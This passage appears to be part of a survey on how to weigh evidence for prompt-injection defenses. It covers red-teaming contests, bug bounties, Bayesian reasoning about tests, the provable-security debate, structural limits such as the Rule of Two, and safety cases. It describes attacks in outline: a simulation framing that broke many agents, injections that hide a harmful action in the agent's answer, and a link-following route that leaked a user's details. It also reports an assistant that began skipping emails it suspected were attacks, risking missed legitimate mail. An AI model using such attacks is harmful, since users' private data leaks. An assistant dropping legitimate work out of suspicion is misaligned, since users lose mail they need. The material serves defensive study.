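Human-written attacks also make a useful fixed benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest, unchanged, on models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded in 58% of cases on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. They succeeded in 32% of cases on Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had measured an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo.

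### The Gray Swan competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to produce every kind of target behavior at least once. The scenarios included jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

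A second contest in late 2025 tested only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios with agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models 271,588 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and against Gemini in all 37.

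To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, make the agent's final answer hide what had happened. A language model judged whether the answer hid it. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official attack success rate, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%. Hidden attacks are more dangerous, but finding out immediately does little to help a user whose agent has already sent away private data.

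Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the rates average over thousands of poor attempts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had broken, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Someone who already has a working attack on Opus therefore has a much better chance than 0.5%.

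The attacks that broke Opus also succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that broke a large Qwen model worked on Opus. A company can therefore learn more from a few attacks on a robust model than from a large collection of attacks on a weak one.

Anthropic proposed this competition and commented on its design, and its models came out best. Participants saw only random pseudonyms for the models, so they had little opportunity to favor any vendor in their attacks. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and some vendors switched off their usual filters at the organizers' request. The results therefore apply more to the models than to finished products.

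| Competition | Participants | Main prizes | Successful share of attempts | Result by scenario or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, first phase | 621 | $10,000 | Under 1% | 17–60% of teams on one level, depending on the defense |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 3.4% | Every target behavior on every model |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | $40,000 | 3.2% | 35–100% of scenarios, depending on the model |
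| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 | $14,600, plus $200 per challenge | 0–44%, depending on the system | All 29 scenarios compared |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data from late 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are particularly useful now that models increasingly resist known attacks. That seems right, but the table shows that a success rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator.

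### When nobody succeeds

In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines in its prompt forbidding it to reveal credentials or follow commands from emails. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody got the secret.

If the 6,000 emails were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.05%. But this bound would apply only to emails like the ones people sent, and they sent about three each. In Microsoft's contest, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat even the weakest detector, far more than most of Irarrázaval's participants sent.

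The assistant's behavior also changed during the test. Irarrázaval recounts in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that after about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An attacker who sends one email to an unsuspecting assistant faces an easier task than the later attackers in this test. An assistant that skips emails may also miss some that its user needs.

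Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made injections much harder, but still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage. Both conclusions are reasonable. A failed campaign is evidence that the agent resists attacks a casual participant can think of in a few minutes.

The second phase of Microsoft's contest provides stronger evidence. In March and April 2025, participants made another 90,916 submissions against improved defenses, including a blocklist that caught paraphrases of earlier attacks. None succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all the defenses combined, even though participants knew roughly how the defenses worked and received feedback, and some had months of experience. The organizers changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes helped. The participants had the narrow goal of making the model send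 a single email with specified contents, so the result doesn't cover attacks that merely mislead the user.

### Skill, time, incentives and instructions

A few people often find most of the important attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of these families each came entirely from a different participant. The broadest family, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If those four people had not taken part, the same models would have looked safer. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a campaign tested the models.

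The length and timing of testing also matter. In the same competition, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas when it ended. People broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, the figure that OpenAI later compared with GPT-Red's 84%. That figure may be low because GPT-5.1 entered only for the second half and received fewer attempts than the other models. A late entry can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's o3 joined the earlier contest late, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had already had practice.

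Prizes affect what people look for. Gray Swan paid 161 participants in the early 2025 contest, with separate prizes for finding many successful attacks, being first to break a particular model, and a newcomer's first success. A prize for the number of successes encourages people to reuse one trick, while a prize for a rare success encourages them to try the hardest targets. People may also keep an attack secret if it is worth more than the prize, and organizers cannot count how many do.

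The instructions may matter as well. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some allowed half an hour and others two weeks, only some required professional expertise, and some reports didn't describe the instructions at all. The team then took instructions from five real exercises, varied them, and gave them to a language model acting as the attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, the model succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Because the attacker was a model trying to elicit harmful content, the experiment is only weak evidence about how people would respond, but it supports the team's advice to publish the instructions along with the results.

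Finally, the result of a campaign can depend on when it ends. An organizer who hasn't committed to an end date can stop before any attack succeeds, or continue until one does. Announcing the date in advance avoids this problem, but doesn't show what a longer campaign would have found.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its systems. Bounties can test the whole product, including the filters and permission checks that competitions often leave out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against commercial agent software. Reflection sponsors the bounty with other developers. According to the report, Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection competition several times through August 2026, which helps keep the results current as companies replace their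 models.

A bounty's result depends on what its rules count as a success. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many forbidden requests) for Claude Fable 5. Within days of the release, a tester claimed a bypass. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Even a real bypass for a few requests would not have contradicted the bounty result, which concerned universal jailbreaks.

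## How far each kind of evidence should change one's confidence

Someone choosing a defense may have a benchmark score, a theorem and a red team's report, all favorable. Bayes' rule gives a way to compare them. A good result should raise confidence in a defense only to the extent that a bad defense would have been unlikely to achieve it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 new defenses are robust, meaning that no attacker within the threat model can beat them with realistic resources, and the other 90 are fragile. Suppose also that the robust defenses pass every test, while 80% of the fragile ones pass a static benchmark and 10% pass a test against an adaptive attacker. Then 82 defenses pass the benchmark (10 robust and 72 fragile), and 19 pass the adaptive test (10 robust and nine fragile).

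If *r* is the prior probability that a defense is robust, and *q* is the share of fragile defenses that pass the test, then

P(robust, given a pass) = *r* / ( *r* + (1 − *r*)·*q* )

Passing the static benchmark raises confidence from 10% to about 12%. Passing the adaptive test raises it to about 53%.

A good score is therefore weak evidence if most fragile defenses would get a similar one. The value of *q* also depends on who runs the test. DataSentinel did well in most of its developers' own adaptive tests, but outsiders broke it within months. If half of all fragile defenses pass their developers' adaptive tests, a pass raises confidence only to 18%.

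### Tests that overlap

In the example, nine fragile defenses survive the adaptive test, and confidence stands at 53%. A second adaptive test that caught 90% of those nine would leave about one and raise confidence to 92%. If it caught only half of them, confidence would rise to 69%. If the second attacker used the same strategies as the first, all nine would pass again and confidence would not change.

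Real tests of prompt injection defenses overlap heavily. Many use AgentDojo's tasks, and He and colleagues found that automated attackers tend to reword a few basic strategies. In this example, ten static benchmarks with independent results would together change one's confidence about as much as one adaptive test, but ten that share the same well-known attacks should change it little more than a single benchmark would. A static benchmark adds nothing after an adaptive test whose attacker has already tried the benchmark's attacks. A second test is most useful when it is likely to find weaknesses the first would miss.

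Repeated attempts at the same test also weaken the evidence. Suppose a team with a fragile idea builds ten versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the adaptive test, and publishes one that passes. The chance that at least one version passes is 65%, so a reader who sees only the published success should be about 15% confident, not 53%. Keeping the test scenarios secret from developers, as Trajectory Labs did with Anthropic, helps prevent this.

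### What a proof can add

A theorem protects a deployed system if the proof is correct, its assumptions hold for that system, and the proven property rules out the harm the user fears. Suppose someone is 99% sure of the proof, 80% sure of the assumptions and 70% sure that the property rules out the harm. The proof can justify at most 70% confidence in the system, or about 55% if the three judgments are independent.

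Checking the proof by computer would remove the 1% doubt about its correctness and raise overall confidence by less than one percentage point. Most of the doubt is about things outside the mathematics, such as whether someone has labeled every data source correctly. This doubt grows with the number of assumptions, since ten independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold have only about a 60% chance of all holding.

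A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, so testers can concentrate on checking those assumptions. For example, they can look for an unlabeled data source without having to guess what an attacker might write. If an assumption fails, the system may still be safe because of luck or another layer of defense, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

### The dispute over provable security

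Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much confidence a security proof deserves. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began a series of critical papers in 2004. Their overview of the series, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), divides such a proof into a description of the system, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions and the proof itself, and gives cases in which each part failed.

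When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and use them to compute a secret key. Both devices then display a six-digit code based on the exchange, and the owner checks that the codes match. In 2009 Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. In 2018 Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the devices could change one coordinate of each point without the owner noticing, because the real code depended only on the other coordinate. In Lindell's mathematical version, the code depended on the whole point, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed the change.

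A correct proof can also guarantee too little. The signature scheme MQDSS had a security proof for its general approach, but the proof gave no guarantee for any particular key size. Its designers chose the sizes based on the best known attacks and claimed that a forgery would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found an attack that took 2⁹⁵ steps, around eight billion times fewer, which did not contradict the theorem.

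Other proofs cover a single user, although a real attacker may not care which of many users they compromise. Koblitz and Menezes describe encryption schemes for which attacking any one of *n* users is *n* times faster than the best known attack on one chosen user. Companies that give agents to millions of people face a similar problem, since an attacker can try the same injection on all of them.

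The replies were angry. Koblitz records in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* that one critic called his position "snobbery at its purest". The more substantial replies argued that proofs are especially necessary against attackers. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) argued that a designer's intuition is a poor guide, because attackers look for whatever the designer didn't expect. With a rigorous argument, the designer doesn't have to guess the attacker's strategy and assumes only limits on the attacker's computing power.

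Boaz Barak, then at Princeton, objected to drawing broad conclusions from a few failures. In a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* (2007), he recommended asking exactly what a proof proves, whether its assumptions are believable and whether it is correct. He conceded that cryptographers had sometimes modeled attacks badly, but he blamed this on the difficulty of cryptography, not on the use of proofs.

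Both sides cite the case of MQV, a key-exchange protocol that checked incoming keys to prevent a known attack. Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster variant with a proof of security and left out the check because the proof didn't seem to need it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the variant were vulnerable to the old attack. Koblitz and Menezes think this shows the danger of trusting a proof over engineering experience. Barak thinks it shows that the field finds and repairs its mistakes because it insists on precise definitions.

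The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack. They object mainly to the word "proof", because it discourages outsiders from asking questions, and would prefer "argument". They also quote *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, in which Herley and van Oorschot point out that a proof guarantees something only about a mathematical system. Determining how much of that guarantee carries over to the real system takes separate evidence.

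Goldreich's advice to prefer simple, clear assumptions is useful for judging proofs about agents. Much of cryptography assumes that a few computational problems can't be solved efficiently, and many people have tried and failed to do so. The assumption that a language model won't follow instructions inside text marked as untrusted has no comparable support. The fence theorem relies on simpler premises. One is that the software revokes the sending tool in time, which an engineer can check by reading the code.

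Failed proofs can also lead to better ones. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Relative security, for example, grew out of research on the Spectre attack.

### Claims that no evidence can refute

Bayes' rule assumes that evidence could either raise or lower confidence in a claim, which isn't true for some security claims. A successful attack refutes the claim that a system's protections were sufficient, but Herley's asymmetry implies that no observation can refute the claim that a protection is necessary.

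Let *Y* be the set of systems that will never suffer a successful attack. Calling a protection necessary means claiming that every system in *Y* has it. A counterexample would be a system in *Y* without the protection, but nobody can observe that a system belongs to *Y*, because a later attack may succeed. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe.

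The vaguer claim that a measure "improves security" has the same problem. Finding no difference between people who use a measure and people who don't doesn't show that it is useless, just as voyages with and without lifeboats are the same unless the ship sinks. The list of recommended measures can therefore only grow as new attacks appear. Following just one such measure, using a different strong password for each of 100 accounts, would require memorizing 4,525 random bits, the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of π.

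Advice about agents can accumulate in the same way. A developer may hear that an agent needs an injection detector, must ask for approval and must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. If an agent without one of these has had no problems, that may be only because no one has attacked it yet.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. This is easier for prompt injection than for passwords, because researchers can attack an agent with and without the measure and see the result the same day. They can then rank measures by how much each one reduces successful attacks and how much it reduces the agent's utility. Such a ranking holds only for the attackers in the test, but it gives a developer a reason to drop a detector that blocks a lot of real work and stops few attacks.

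Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human approval, which many people treat as the safe fallback. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one of the permission requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

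Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, the result contradicts the specific claim that people reliably catch dangerous commands among dozens of routine ones. It doesn't refute the general claim that agents need human approval, and Herley's argument implies that no experiment could.

### The track record as a prior

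The illustrative prior of 10% affected the answers as much as the tests did. The table shows the result of the same calculation with other priors.

| Prior | After passing the static test | After passing the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 12% | 53% |
| 30% | 35% | 81% |

The history of similar defenses can help in choosing a prior. The longest comparable record is for image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Nasr and colleagues, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others, report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

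That problem was much better defined than prompt injection. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even so, a decade of work has left it largely unsolved, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They expect the problem to be harder still for language models, because an attacker can write almost anything and success is often a matter of judgment. Grading is also less reliable. In the extreme case, a defense that used the test's own grader as a filter would get a perfect score whatever it let through.

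Rando and colleagues also note that some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, because the model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context. That gives little reason for optimism about prompt injection, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Rando and colleagues also wrote that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks, but OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers in one comparison. Fragile defenses are less likely to pass tests that use better attackers, so a pass now can be stronger evidence than it was in 2025.

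The track record of defenses for image classifiers is mainly evidence about in-band defenses, which rely on the model itself to resist attack. No outside rule can determine what a picture shows, but ordinary software can block an agent from paying a stranger. Systems like CaMeL and FIDES use this kind of outside control, so they need a separate prior, and their own track record is short.

One objection to using this history is that breakers choose their targets. Researchers may attack the defenses that look weakest, and a team that fails to break one may never publish the attempt. The breakers are also a small group. Carlini and Tramèr worked on the 2020 paper, the one by Rando and colleagues, and the twelve-defense study. If all the successful attacks are on weak defenses, a run of broken defenses is weak evidence about the rest. Barak made a similar complaint about Koblitz's anecdotes.

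The objection has some merit. Even if the twelve defenses had been a random sample, twelve failures would be compatible with up to about 22% of all defenses being robust, by the usual 95% bound. They weren't random, so the true share could be higher. But the selection may also have favored stronger defenses, because breaking a well-known defense with an excellent score earns more credit than breaking an obscure one, and most of the twelve had such scores. Testing every defense accepted at a particular conference, and publishing the failed attacks along with the successful ones, would give a fairer record.

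How attackers choose their targets affects only one's prior confidence in defenses that nobody has broken yet. Once an attack has worked on a defense, the attacker's reason for choosing that defense doesn't matter.

### Relying on structural limits

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what to rely on. Willison trusts limits that ordinary software enforces. He warns of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. He thinks the only solution is to remove one of the three. He prefers a sandbox to AI-based protections, which leave him unconvinced because they don't behave the same way every time.

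Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three properties. Its developer could limit it to messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or restrict whom it may write to. If the task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session, for example by researching on the web and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

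A developer can apply the rule at the design stage without estimating how often the model resists injections. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misleading answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Willison, who likes the general approach, pointed out another gap: an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He wrote that adding an exception for that combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

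The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is a problem for the rule's fallback on human approval, but how often the agent asks may matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may therefore be better at reviewing one important decision than many small ones.

Structural limits can also contain mistakes. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an injection couldn't send private data out in a made-up address. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this limit by using the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that ability, which clearly and completely closed the route. Retraining a model rarely does that.

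If an agent obeys a particular limit and still causes the harm that limit was meant to prevent, supporters of this position should conclude that they were wrong about that limit. Their stronger claim is that agents need such limits at all, so years without an incident wouldn't refute it. Meta says its rule should apply "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", but doesn't say what result would count as reliable. A reasonable standard would be that well-funded independent attackers who know the whole defense repeatedly fail to break it on several successive models.

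Willison forecast that coding agents would have a security "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost after years of tolerated risk. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) says he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. The deadline makes the forecast testable, as Herley's argument requires. A year without a disaster would count against Willison's estimate of the danger, but not against the advice to remove one of the three abilities.

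### Lowering the measured rates

The large labs put more weight on finding attacks, training against them and measuring the results. ITPro quotes OpenAI's hope that a fast response to new attacks can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". This approach allows an agent to both read users' mail and act on it, which most users want.

Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had withheld. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic never had access to the withheld attacks, this is decent evidence that the improvement extends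 beyond the attacks used to develop it.

The zero successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code are weaker evidence for auto mode than they seem. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the systems in the test, so many fragile systems might have passed. Even with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The same evaluation gives better evidence about OpenAI's equivalent check, which lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

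Rehberger's later attack on auto mode shows that auto mode doesn't make an agent safe to leave unattended, but it leaves open how well Claude resists prompt injection in the strict sense. Willison added a correction to his account of the attack because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. It ran code without noticing that the code would load a malicious file. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

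Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. They disagree mainly about whether the remaining risk is acceptable when an agent has private data and a way to send it out.

"Materially reduce real-world risk over time" is too vague to refute because it gives neither an amount nor a date. A laboratory could make it testable by publishing a target, such as halving the success rate of new independent attackers within a year, with budget and utility unchanged. The approach would be failing if success rates fell in the company's own tests but not against new independent attackers, or if measured rates improved while users lost as much to injections as before. Checking users' losses would require incident reports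 and a count of the people using agents, since wider use alone can increase losses.

### Combining both in a written safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For an agent, it could combine structural limits on the worst outcomes with measured rates of the remaining harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar document, which it calls a threat model. The threat model should show that the agent's authority stays limited even if someone has manipulated the agent, and specify which changes will trigger a new review.

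The guide's "maximum completed effect" is useful here. It means the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the project tells it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. According to the guide, "Instructions alone are a weak defense", so separate software blocks unsafe changes and lets the agent propose a fix but not adopt it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful.

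In a safety case for the email assistant, the company might claim that the software never sends mail to an address the user hasn't approved, and that at most 2% of adaptive injections produce a misleading summary. If it expects 500 hostile emails a year, it should expect up to ten misleading summaries and no private mail sent to unapproved addresses. These numbers are illustrative too, but claims this specific can be tested against what happens. One private message sent to an unapproved address would refute the first claim. Thirty misleading summaries in a year would mean that the company had underestimated the attacks' success rate or their number.

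Safety cases share the weaknesses of proofs and tests. A safety case may rest on dozens of premises, each a little doubtful, and the people who write it usually want to release the product. If the same text fools both a detector and the agent's own model, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the combined risk. Koblitz and Menezes's preferred word, "argument", suits a safety case well, because outsiders need to feel free to question it.

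The parts of the case also go out of date at different speeds. A new model immediately makes the measured 2% unreliable, but the limit on recipients remains valid as long as the surrounding software, tools and list of approved addresses stay the same.
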